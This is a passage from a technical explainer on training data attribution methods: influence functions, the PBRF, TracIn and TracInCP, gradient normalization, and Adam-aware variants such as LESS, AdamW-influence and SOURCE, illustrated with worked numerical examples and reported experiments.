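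To reduce computation, Grosse and colleagues analyzed only the model's MLP layers, which process each word separately and contain most of the parameters. They left out the attention layers, which pass information between words. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a small language model. Attention held 25% of the analyzed parameters but contributed 14.5% of the influence. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523, a noticeable loss, though the paper calls it insubstantial. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that EK-FAC does worse on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, than on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, EK-FAC needs extra assumptions about how positions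 in the image relate to each other.

### Poor agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on 10% of MNIST. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and trained the network further without it. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86, even though the network hadn't converged and its Hessian needed damping.

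Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that how well influence estimates match the measured effect of removing an example depends heavily on the network. They began with Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, because they could compute the exact Hessian there and rule out solver errors. To get reference values, they removed an example and continued training from the finished parameters. The rank correlation between the estimates and these values was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Weight decay probably helps because it adds curvature in every direction, which brings the loss closer to the bowl shape the derivation needs.

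This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to predict the result of retraining. A more accurate solver can't fix the problem, because the estimates were wrong even with the exact Hessian.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts. They started with ordinary retraining and turned it into the influence estimate one change at a time:

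- The *warm-start gap* comes from continuing with the trained parameters instead of starting again from the original random ones. A neural network has many good solutions, and the two starting points can lead to different ones.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which penalizes movement away from the trained parameters.
- The *non-convergence gap* arises because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. Training one for longer changes it whether or not an example is missing, and an influence function leaves out this extra change.
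- *Linearization error* comes from following a tangent instead of a curve, as in the example of the mean.
- *Solver error* comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

For each network, Bae and colleagues picked 20 random training examples and removed them one at a time. They trained a separate network for each intermediate version of the problem and computed the final estimate with LiSSA and the Gauss–Newton approximation. To measure each part, they took the average distance between the outputs of neighbouring versions on the training set. These distances depend on the scale of the outputs, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows:

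| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumour data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

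In the three neural networks, nearly all of the disagreement comes from the warm start, damping and incomplete training. These change the problem that the calculation solves, whereas linearization and solver errors make the solution less accurate. Linearization and solver errors are larger in the transformer than in the other networks, but they still contribute far less to the disagreement than the other three sources.

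### The quantity that influence functions approximate

Bae and colleagues call the solution of the changed problem the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For trained parameters θˢ, which need not be at a minimum, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/n)·Σₖ D(f(xₖ, θ), f(xₖ, θˢ)) − (1/n)·ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here f(x, θ) is the network's raw outputs. The first term keeps the outputs on all training examples close to their current values, as measured by the Bregman divergence D. For the usual classification loss, this amounts to training the network on its own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on example i, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The PBRF therefore describes how the existing network would change if we worsened its fit to photograph i while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

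Influence functions estimate the PBRF much better than they estimate retraining. Bae and colleagues tested the predicted changes in test loss for five networks trained on 10% of MNIST. Across the networks, the predictions' correlation with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, with continued training from −0.28 to 0.51, and with the PBRF from 0.81 to 0.99. Rankings agreed less consistently with the PBRF. LeNet, a small convolutional network, had an ordinary correlation of 0.93 but a rank correlation of only 0.52. Each figure is rough because it comes from just 20 deletions, but the gap between the PBRF and retraining is too large to be due to chance.

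In a second experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and took the difference to cancel the effect of longer training. On four datasets, the correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the estimates' apparent failure had come from comparing a network trained for longer with one that had stopped earlier.

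For some tasks, such as finding mislabeled examples, the PBRF is an adequate substitute for retraining. When Bae and colleagues gave 10% of the training digits random labels and ranked all digits by PBRF self-influence, the top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Ranking by influence functions worked similarly well. But the PBRF doesn't describe what happens when a model is retrained, which an engineer needs to know to predict whether the new model would still make a certain mistake.

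The same caution applies to the language-model results. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF on models with up to 810 million parameters, and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and more accurate than a plain product of gradients without the Hessian. This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF well, but they acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects of interest. They expect it to miss large reorganizations of the network during training.

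### Influence functions as a limit of long training

Another way to estimate the effect of an example is to follow it through training, step by step. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t change as example i loses weight in the average loss. Averaged over batches, one step of SGD updates it as follows:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)rₜ + η∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ)

The first term carries forward the effects of earlier steps, changed by the curvature H at the current parameters. The second term is the direct effect of giving the example less weight at this step. This method, called *unrolled differentiation*, doesn't require a single minimum or a finished network, but it takes a lot of computation for long training runs.

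If training converges, r does too. Setting rₜ₊₁ = rₜ gives Hr = ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ), so r = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ), which is the influence function again. In the example of the mean, with H = 1, a gradient of −6 and η = 0.5, r starts at 0, moves to −3, −4.5 and −5.25, and approaches −6. Dividing −6 by 4 gives the earlier estimate of −1.5.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) proved a version of this for SGD without requiring a bowl-shaped loss. The result holds if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, training ends in a local minimum, and the shape of the loss there meets some technical conditions. In completely flat directions, where H has no inverse, unrolled differentiation can contain an extra part that the influence function misses, but that part hardly affected predictions in the paper's tests. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the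 correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates.

Schioppa and colleagues had been less hopeful about long training. They too showed that influence functions don't require a bowl-shaped loss. If the Hessian has an inverse, a small change in the training loss moves a stationary point, where all slopes are zero, to another one nearby. But retraining may not reach that point. When they trained on the original and the slightly changed loss, the two sets of parameters drifted apart until influence functions no longer predicted the difference. They therefore recommend using the estimates only for a limited number of further training steps, for example to correct a wrong prediction by fine-tuning briefly on the examples that influenced it.

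The two results are compatible, because the theorem concerns an infinitesimal change in an example's weight and a learning rate that shrinks until the network settles. Removing an example is a finite change, and a network that stops training while its learning rate is still high may be far from that limit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that a poor match with a single retrained network doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because training runs differ by chance.

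## Tracing the effect through training with TracIn

TracIn uses the actual training run to estimate each training example's effect from the change in loss at the steps that used it. Unlike an influence function, it doesn't require an inverse Hessian or a network that has reached a minimum.

### The drop in loss at each step

Suppose SGD uses one training example per step. Each step moves the parameters from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, and the loss on test photograph j changes with them. Garima and colleagues define the ideal influence of example i on j as the total drop in the loss on j over the steps that used i:

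ideal(i, j) = sum of ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ) − ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ₊₁) over the steps t that used i

Every step belongs to exactly one example. Adding up the influences of all the training examples therefore adds up the changes over all the steps, and the intermediate losses cancel:

sum of ideal(i, j) over all i = loss on j before training − loss on j after training

If the loss on a tiger photograph falls from 4.6 to 0.1 during training, the influences of the 50,000 training images on that loss add up to exactly 4.5. Leave-one-out effects don't add up this way. They could all be close to zero if every image in the dataset had a duplicate.

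Computing the ideal influence requires measuring the loss on j before and after every training step, so an engineer has to choose j before training starts. Batches cause another problem, because a step that uses 100 images produces a single change in loss, and there is no obvious rule for dividing it among them.

A linear approximation solves both problems. For a small step, the change in the loss on j is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters:

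ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ) + ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ)ᵀ(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

SGD with one example changes the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ), so the drop in loss is about ηₜ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ), the learning rate times the product of the two gradients. With a batch of b examples, the change in the parameters is an average of b gradients, and the estimated drop splits into b terms, one for each example. TracIn adds up an example's terms over the whole run:

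TracIn(i, j) = sum of (ηₜ/b) · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ) over the steps t whose batch contains i

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on i also lowers the loss on j. The score is then positive, and i is a proponent of j. If they point in opposite directions, the score is negative and i is an opponent of j.

### One step by hand

As an example, a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with parameters θ = (0, 0). The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The test example has x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The model predicts 0, so the test loss is 0.5. The gradient of this loss is the error (prediction minus y) times x, which is (−1, 0) for the test example.

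| | Training example A | Training example B |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | (1, 1) and 1 | (1, 0) and −1 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Estimated drop in test loss | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 |
| Parameters after one step | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Test loss after one step | ½ × 0.9² = 0.405 | ½ × 1.1² = 0.605 |
| True drop in test loss | 0.095 | −0.105 |

A is a proponent and B an opponent. Both estimates are too high by 0.005 because the linear approximation leaves out the curvature of the test loss. The missing second-order term is half the curvature times the square of the movement. Here the test loss has curvature 1 along the first parameter and none along the second, and both steps move the first parameter by 0.1, so the term is ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. It raises the loss whichever way the parameter moves, so A is slightly less helpful and B slightly more harmful than estimated.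 Halving the learning rate halves the estimates and reduces the error to a quarter of its size.

If A and B are in the same batch, their average gradient is (0, −0.5), so the step changes only the second parameter and leaves the test loss at 0.5. Dividing the change in test loss equally between them would give each a score of 0. TracIn gives A 0.05 and B −0.05, which also add up to 0 but show that the two examples had opposite effects on the test loss.

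Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that classifies MNIST digits. For 100 test digits, they compared the estimated and actual change in loss at each training step and found a correlation of 0.978.

### Replaying the run from checkpoints

TracIn in this form still needs the parameters at every step and a record of which examples were in each batch. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only saved checkpoints:

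TracInCP(i, j) = sum of ηₖ · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₖ)ᵀ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₖ) over the checkpoints k

Here θₖ denotes the parameters saved at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the learning rate in the stretch of training leading up to it. The formula assumes that training used each example once in that stretch, when the parameters were θₖ. It also omits the factor 1/b, which doesn't affect the ranking as long as the batch size stays the same.

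TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, so the result no longer depends on which batch an example landed in. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that under the ideal definition, two identical copies of a photograph can get scores that differ by orders of magnitude, while TracInCP always gives them the same score. It can also score images that were never in the training set, by estimating what a training step on them would have done at each checkpoint.

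The last layer of a classifier shows what makes an example a proponent or an opponent. Its gradient is built from two vectors: the errors in the class probabilities, and the features that the layer receives from the rest of the network. The product of two such gradients is

(errors on i · errors on j) × (features of i · features of j)

Suppose the network gives a test photograph of a tiger a probability of 0.6 for "tiger" and 0.4 for "leopard", so its errors are (−0.4, 0.4). A training photograph of a tiger with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has errors (−0.2, 0.2), and the dot product of the two error vectors is 0.16. A training photograph of a leopard with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 has errors (0.3, −0.3), which gives a dot product of −0.24. Multiplying each dot product by the similarity of the two photographs' features makes tigers that look like the test photograph strong proponents and leopards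 that look like it strong opponents.

Garima and colleagues found this pattern in ImageNet, where the opponents of a church image were images of castles and the opponents of a Boston bull terrier image were images of French bulldogs. In a collection of Wikipedia abstracts, the strongest opponents of an article on the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña were articles about artists with ties to politics, including a Polish poet who was also a politician and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. Garima and colleagues use these cases to illustrate what the method can find, not to test its accuracy.

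### Choosing checkpoints, layers and projections

The most useful checkpoints come from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and against relying on the final checkpoint alone, which can give noisy scores. Checkpoints taken after training has converged add little because the gradients are so small. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than scores from the last checkpoint did, and checkpoints chosen for a large drop in loss did better than the same number at even intervals.

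Different checkpoints also pick out different examples. When the researchers searched CIFAR-10 for wrong labels, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint at epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks with the one at epoch 150. They suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

Many models are published without intermediate checkpoints. *Bergson* notes that when only the final parameters are public, as with Llama and Qwen, methods that follow training can analyze only a user's own fine-tuning. TracInCP has the same limitation.

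Leaving out **layers** shortens the gradients, and usually only the last layer is kept. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two-part product above takes about 3,000 multiplications, while multiplying the full gradients takes 2 million. But the last layer alone can miss harmful training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe attacks that plant such examples, some of them visible in a network's last layer and others only in its first. They also describe a variant for language models that uses the word-embedding layer, where each word has its own parameters, and compares only the words that occur in both texts.

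**Random projection** shortens the gradients without choosing a layer. It multiplies each gradient of length p by the same d-by-p matrix of random numbers, which have mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is much smaller than p. On average, the dot product of two shortened gradients equals that of the originals, and a larger d reduces the random error. For a fully connected layer, Garima and colleagues project the errors and the features separately with two small matrices, which avoids writing out the full gradient. They used 1,472 numbers per gradient for ImageNet. Joining the shortened gradients from all checkpoints into one vector per training example makes finding the top proponents a standard nearest-neighbour search.

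### Finding mislabelled examples

For self-influence, i and j are the same example, and the formula becomes

self(i) = sum of ηₖ · ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₖ)‖² over the checkpoints k

Self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths, so it can never be negative. A cat image mislabelled "chair" keeps producing long gradients because the rest of the data pulls the network away from that label. To find errors, an engineer sorts the training set by self-influence, highest first. Unusual but correctly labelled images, such as white tigers, will also be near the top, so somebody has to look at each image before deleting or relabelling it.

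Garima and colleagues used this task as their main test. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, then gave 10% of the training images the wrong label to which this classifier assigned the highest probability, and trained a ResNet-56 on the relabeled data. The wrong labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. The experiment compared TracInCP with influence functions and with representer points, a method that writes the last layer's output as a weighted sum over the training examples. All three methods used only the last layer, and TracInCP used every 30th checkpoint from a run of 270 epochs.

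In the top 20% of its ranking, TracInCP found more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the other two methods found less than half. Correcting the labels it found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results, so the learning rates mattered little here. On MNIST, TracInCP again did better than the other two methods, and step-by-step TracIn did slightly better than TracInCP.

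Using several checkpoints probably explains much of this lead. By the end of training, the CIFAR-10 network had reached 99.6% accuracy on its training set, wrong labels included, so many mislabelled images no longer had a high loss. At earlier checkpoints, the network had not yet fitted them, and their loss was still high. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a comparison on mislabelled MNIST digits that supports this. It uses average precision, which is 100 if every wrong label ranks above every correct one. Influence functions computed with LiSSA scored 95.0, TracIn with only the last checkpoint 94.0, and TracIn with ten checkpoints 98.7. When each gradient was randomly projected down to 100 numbers, the product of gradients at the end of training still scored 93.9.

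These results are weak evidence about cross-influence, because ranking examples by self-influence uses only the lengths of the gradients, while explaining a prediction also depends on their directions.

### What happens between checkpoints

TracInCP can miss most of a training example's effect on the test loss. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ that starts at 0, a test loss of ½(θ − 1)², and a training set of two identical copies of the test example. Training alternates between the copies with a learning rate of 0.5, which is far too large for a real network but keeps the numbers simple. Each step halves the distance to 1, so θ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. The test loss starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.

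With a checkpoint at the end of each epoch, TracInCP gives each copy a score of 0.033. Together the scores add up to 0.067, compared with a total drop in loss of 0.5, because most of the drop came before the first checkpoint. With checkpoints at the start of each epoch instead, each copy gets 0.533, and the total is more than twice the true drop. Real runs have smaller steps, but practitioners use far fewer checkpoints than epochs. TracInCP scores are therefore better for ranking examples than for estimating what share of the drop in loss each one caused.

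Newer software can record more of the training run. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a way to capture each example's gradient during training, from quantities that the training step already computes and normally throws away. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, can also save gradients at every step. These records cover only the training examples, but TracIn also needs the test example's gradient at the same parameters. The engineer must still choose the test examples in advance, save the parameters, or make do with test gradients from a few checkpoints.

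Chance differences between training runs also affect the scores. Vary and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to average the scores over several independently trained networks.

### Credit for a step and the effect of removal

In the example with two copies, the ideal definition gives 0.4 to the copy that training used first and 0.1 to the other. Removing either copy would not change the final θ, because training on the remaining one also brings θ to 1. TracIn shows which examples moved the parameters in this run, not what would have happened without one of them.

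The two differ because later training can make up for a missing example. Unrolled differentiation accounts for this with the factor I − ηH, which equals 0.5 here, so each later step halves the difference that a missing example made. TracIn has no such factor, so it counts the effect of an early step in full even if other examples would soon have had the same effect.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compare TracIn with HyDRA, a form of unrolled differentiation. HyDRA's fast version sets the curvature to zero to save time. Ignoring weight decay as well gives almost the same formula as TracIn's, except that it uses the final network's test gradient at every step. TracIn should therefore come closest to a removal estimate when later steps undo little of an example's effect, as in a short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate.

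The difference matters in long runs. A photograph of an orange tiger from an early batch may get a high TracIn score for lowering the loss on many other tiger photographs, even though hundreds of similar photographs could have taken its place and its memorization score is only 0.01. The TracIn score can help an engineer find out where the network learned about tigers, but it isn't useful for predicting the effect of removing a photograph.

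### Large gradients and normalization

A product of two gradients can be large because they point the same way or because one of them is very long. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, and that examples the network gets wrong or is unsure about tend to appear influential for every test example. Garima and colleagues filtered misclassified training examples out of the lists in their Wikipedia and ImageNet illustrations because these examples were strong proponents or opponents of many test examples.

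We can add a training example C, with x = (0.2, 1) and y = 10, to the hand calculation. Its gradient at θ = (0, 0) is (−2, −10), which points mostly in a different direction from the test gradient (−1, 0), but its estimated effect is still 0.2, twice that of A. For another test example with x = (0, 1) and y = 1, the estimates are 1.0 for C and 0.1 for A. C ranks first in both cases, so an engineer can learn little about either prediction from its high rank.

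The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction affects the score. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this for both the training and the test gradient at every checkpoint and call the result *gradient aggregated similarity*. For the original test example, A now scores 0.71 and C scores 0.20.

C's high score was accurate, though, because one step on C lowers the test loss by 0.18, nearly twice as much as a step on A. Normalized scores don't estimate this drop, so they don't add up to the total drop in loss. They also give a late checkpoint, where the network has almost stopped learning, as much weight as an early one. Normalizing makes self-influence useless, because the dot product of any normalized gradient with itself is 1. It is therefore better to keep the gradient lengths when looking for wrong labels, although removing them often works better for finding the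 examples behind a particular prediction.

Normalization helps more on some data than on other data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. Only these documents could have taught the model the answers. A harder version added short decoys that looked like the test questions but concerned other functions. A separate task used invented rules for sorting objects. When N documents taught a fact, the researchers scored each method by the share of those documents it ranked in its top N. TracIn used eight checkpoints, and the table gives averages over several values of N.

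| Task | TracIn | TracIn, normalized | TracIn, log-odds | TracIn, log-odds and normalized | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with decoys | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Sorting rules | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Normalization helped a little on the functions and not at all on the rules. Keyword search, which uses no gradients, did far better, partly because the function names and the wording of the rules were distinctive. The model was also trained with a variant of Adam, while TracIn's formula assumes plain SGD.

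Changing the loss used for the gradients helped much more. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the *negative log-odds*, −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth as long. After fine-tuning, the model is confident about the tokens that state the fact, so they contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient. Dividing the whole gradient by its length can't restore their contributions, because it scales every token's contribution equally. Using the log-odds gradient removes the factor 1 − p from each token separately.

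When decoys were included, the log-odds gradient worked well only when combined with normalization. The decoys were about 12 tokens long, compared with roughly 250 for the real documents, and averaging over a document's tokens favours short texts.

Like normalization, switching to the log-odds gradient means the score no longer has TracIn's original meaning, because the model was trained on the ordinary loss. The log-odds gradient may still be better at finding documents whose removal affects the model. On a separate set of real-world facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. They didn't test TracIn there, but they did test the plain product of gradients at the end of training, which amounts to TracIn with one checkpoint. With that ranking, accuracy fell by 7%. When they switched to log-odds and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens,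 it fell by 23%.

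## Correcting the estimate for Adam and momentum

TracIn's formula assumes that each training step updates the parameters using the plain average of the batch's gradients. SGD works this way, but engineers train most large models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each gradient and mix it with earlier ones. For these models, the formula describes different steps from the ones taken in training, a problem called *optimizer mismatch*. This is an error to remove, unlike optimizer discrepancy, the difference between SAM and SGD training, which researchers deliberately measure as a signal.

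### What Adam does to a gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. If gₜ is the batch gradient at step t, the update for each parameter is

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides mₜ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and vₜ by 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct the resulting bias toward zero. The hats mark the corrected values, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

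The first average, m, carries part of each gradient into later steps, an effect called *momentum*. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, 10% of a gradient takes effect at its own step, 9% at the next and 8.1% at the one after. About 90% has taken effect after 22 steps. The second average, v, rescales the gradient. Dividing by √v̂ makes parameters move less if their recent gradients have been large, and more if they have been small.

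This rescaling can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, and gradients for the first have usually been ten times as large as those for the second, so √v̂ is (10, 1). The test example's gradient is (−1, −1).

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−4, −1) | (−1, −2) |
| Product with the test gradient | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient divided by √v̂ | (−0.4, −1) | (−0.1, −2) |
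| Product after rescaling | 1.4 | 2.1 |

TracIn ranks A first because A has a large gradient along the first parameter. But Adam moves that parameter only a tenth as far for the same gradient, so B lowers the test loss more.

The table makes an approximation by treating v̂ as fixed. TracIn can divide an SGD step among the examples in the batch, but Adam's v̂ contains the square of the whole batch's gradient, so each example also changes how far the others move the parameters.

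### Adam-aware gradient products

The simplest correction keeps TracIn's sum over checkpoints and replaces the training example's gradient with the step Adam would take on it. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this to pick fine-tuning data that would teach a language model a particular skill:

LESS(i, j) = sum of ηₖ · cos(∇ℓ(zⱼ, θₖ), Γ(zᵢ, θₖ)) over the checkpoints k

Here Γ is the Adam step for example i, computed from the averages m and v saved at checkpoint k and leaving out the learning rate. The test example keeps its ordinary gradient because training takes no step on it. The cosine normalizes both vectors, which keeps short texts from ranking too high.

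The correction requires saving m and v along with the parameters at each checkpoint, which triples the storage. Xia and colleagues kept this manageable by training only a small add-on to the model, less than 2% of its size, for four epochs on 5% of the data. They projected each of about 270,000 candidates to 8,192 numbers at each of the four checkpoints, which takes 17.7 GB at two bytes per number. Computing these numbers took 48 hours on one GPU, after which selecting data for a new skill took less than a minute.

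Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the 5% of the data that LESS ranked highest gave an average score of 49.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for a random 5%. When Xia and colleagues skipped the preliminary training, the score fell to 46.2. But they also had to switch to the SGD formula for that test, because the published model came without m and v, so the drop doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting for Adam.

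*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses LESS scores as a table of similarities between test examples and candidate training examples. This is reasonable because LESS, like TracIn, scores a training example by how training steps on it change the test loss, and doesn't estimate the effect of removing it from the training set.

### Following a missing gradient to the end of training

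*SGD-influence*, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a form of unrolled differentiation. It leaves example i out of one step, s, and estimates how the resulting difference changes over the remaining steps until training ends at step T:

SGD-influence(i, j) = (η/b) · ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₛ)

Computing the middle factors, which account for the later steps, requires the parameters at every step. One copy of a network with 10 million parameters takes 40 MB, so storing a run of 50,000 steps would take 2 terabytes. A faster version from 2025 goes through the recorded run once, backwards, and produces one vector per training example. The dot product of this vector with any test gradient gives the score.

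Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived the corresponding method for AdamW. It follows the changes in three quantities instead of one:

1. At step s, subtract example i's share from the batch gradient. This changes both m and v, and so the parameters.
2. At each later step, the changed parameters produce a different batch gradient. The difference is the Hessian times the change in the parameters.
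3. This difference enters m and v, which also carry forward the changes from earlier steps.
4. At the end of training, multiply the change in the parameters by the test example's gradient.

*AdamW-influence* needs the recorded gradients that the faster SGD version uses, plus m and v at every step. With batches of 64 examples, m and v add only about 3% to the stored data, because the 64 separate gradients take up most of the space. However, memory and computing time for the backward pass triple.

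Random projection no longer works for shortening the gradients, because it mixes the parameters and AdamW rescales each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters, and for language models they average the scores over ten such subsets.

### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues sort the errors of methods that follow training into three categories:

- *Config-level* errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure. Replaying the training log takes care of the batches, the order of the data and the learning rates, which leaves the optimizer as the main problem.
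- *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations, chiefly from treating the effect of a removal as linear.
- *System-level* errors come from rounding and from GPUs that don't repeat a calculation exactly. They affect retraining too, and were small in the experiments.

To measure these errors, the researchers left one example out of a single step, repeated the rest of the recorded run and compared the test losses. They did this for 200 training examples and 500 test images, using two small networks trained for one epoch on 4,992 MNIST digits. One network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and the other was convolutional. Each example appeared only once in the run, so leaving it out of one step removed it from training. The starting parameters and batches stayed the same, so random variation between runs did not affect the comparison.

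The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects. The last two columns are for networks that the researchers trained with SGD instead, as a check.

| Network and learning rate | AdamW training: AdamW-influence | AdamW training: SGD-influence | SGD training: AdamW-influence | SGD training: SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.707 |
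| Fully connected, 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 | 0.447 | 0.939 |
| Fully connected, 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.968 |
| Convolutional, 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.808 |
| Convolutional, 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional, 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 | 0.461 | 0.613 |

The formula that matches the optimizer is more accurate in every row, so AdamW-influence is the better method here only for models trained with AdamW. Matching the formula also helped on larger models trained with AdamW. It raised the correlation from 0.480 to 0.842 on GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, and from 0.330 to 0.665 on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

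Scores corrected to match the optimizer still hardly agree with the actual effects at a learning rate of 0.001, a common setting for Adam. The high correlations at 0.00001 are less impressive than they look, because the networks had barely begun to learn. An AdamW step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so no parameter can have moved much more than 0.0008 over the 78 steps of this run.

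For the fully connected network, Deng and colleagues also split the error of SGD-influence into parts. The part that disappears with AdamW-influence is due to optimizer mismatch, and nearly all of the rest comes from the linear approximation. The share due to mismatch grows as the learning rate falls, and it is larger for examples that the network saw late in training. The relative gains in the table are often largest at high learning rates, but a large relative gain can remove little of the error. For example, the convolutional network's rise from 0.015 to 0.090 is a sixfold improvement that still leaves the scores nearly useless.

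The linear approximation adds some error at every step, and more when the steps are large, so it is most accurate with a low learning rate and few steps left. For examples in the last few batches, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the largest errors. Its predictions had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual errors, which is high enough to flag scores that an engineer shouldn't rely on.

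### Dividing the run into segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that doesn't require recording every training step. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as varying randomly around a constant average within each one. A formula for each segment then replaces the long product of curvature factors.

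For a segment of K steps and a direction with curvature c, SOURCE uses two quantities:

share of an earlier effect that survives the segment = exp(−ηKc)

multiplier for the example's gradient within the segment = (1 − exp(−ηKc)) / c

SOURCE behaves like an influence function in steep directions and like TracIn in flat ones. For example, if η = 0.1 and K = 100, then ηK = 10. In a steep direction with c = 1, almost none of the earlier effect survives and the multiplier is about 1, the same as the 1/c in an influence function. In a nearly flat direction with c = 0.01, about 90% survives and the multiplier is 9.5. TracIn, which adds up the steps, would give 10, while an influence function without damping would give 100, as if training had continued long enough to reach the minimum.

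The formula also suggests a damping constant for influence functions, 1/(ηK), which users otherwise have to choose by trial and error. Here it is 0.1, and adding it to the curvature gives a multiplier of 9.1 in the flat direction, close to SOURCE's 9.5.

SOURCE requires a few checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps in each segment, but no record of which batch contained which example. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and fit EK-FAC and computed the training gradients at each one, which takes six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* also describes a faster version that first averages the parameters within each segment. If the six checkpoints formed three segments, this version would take only three times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function.

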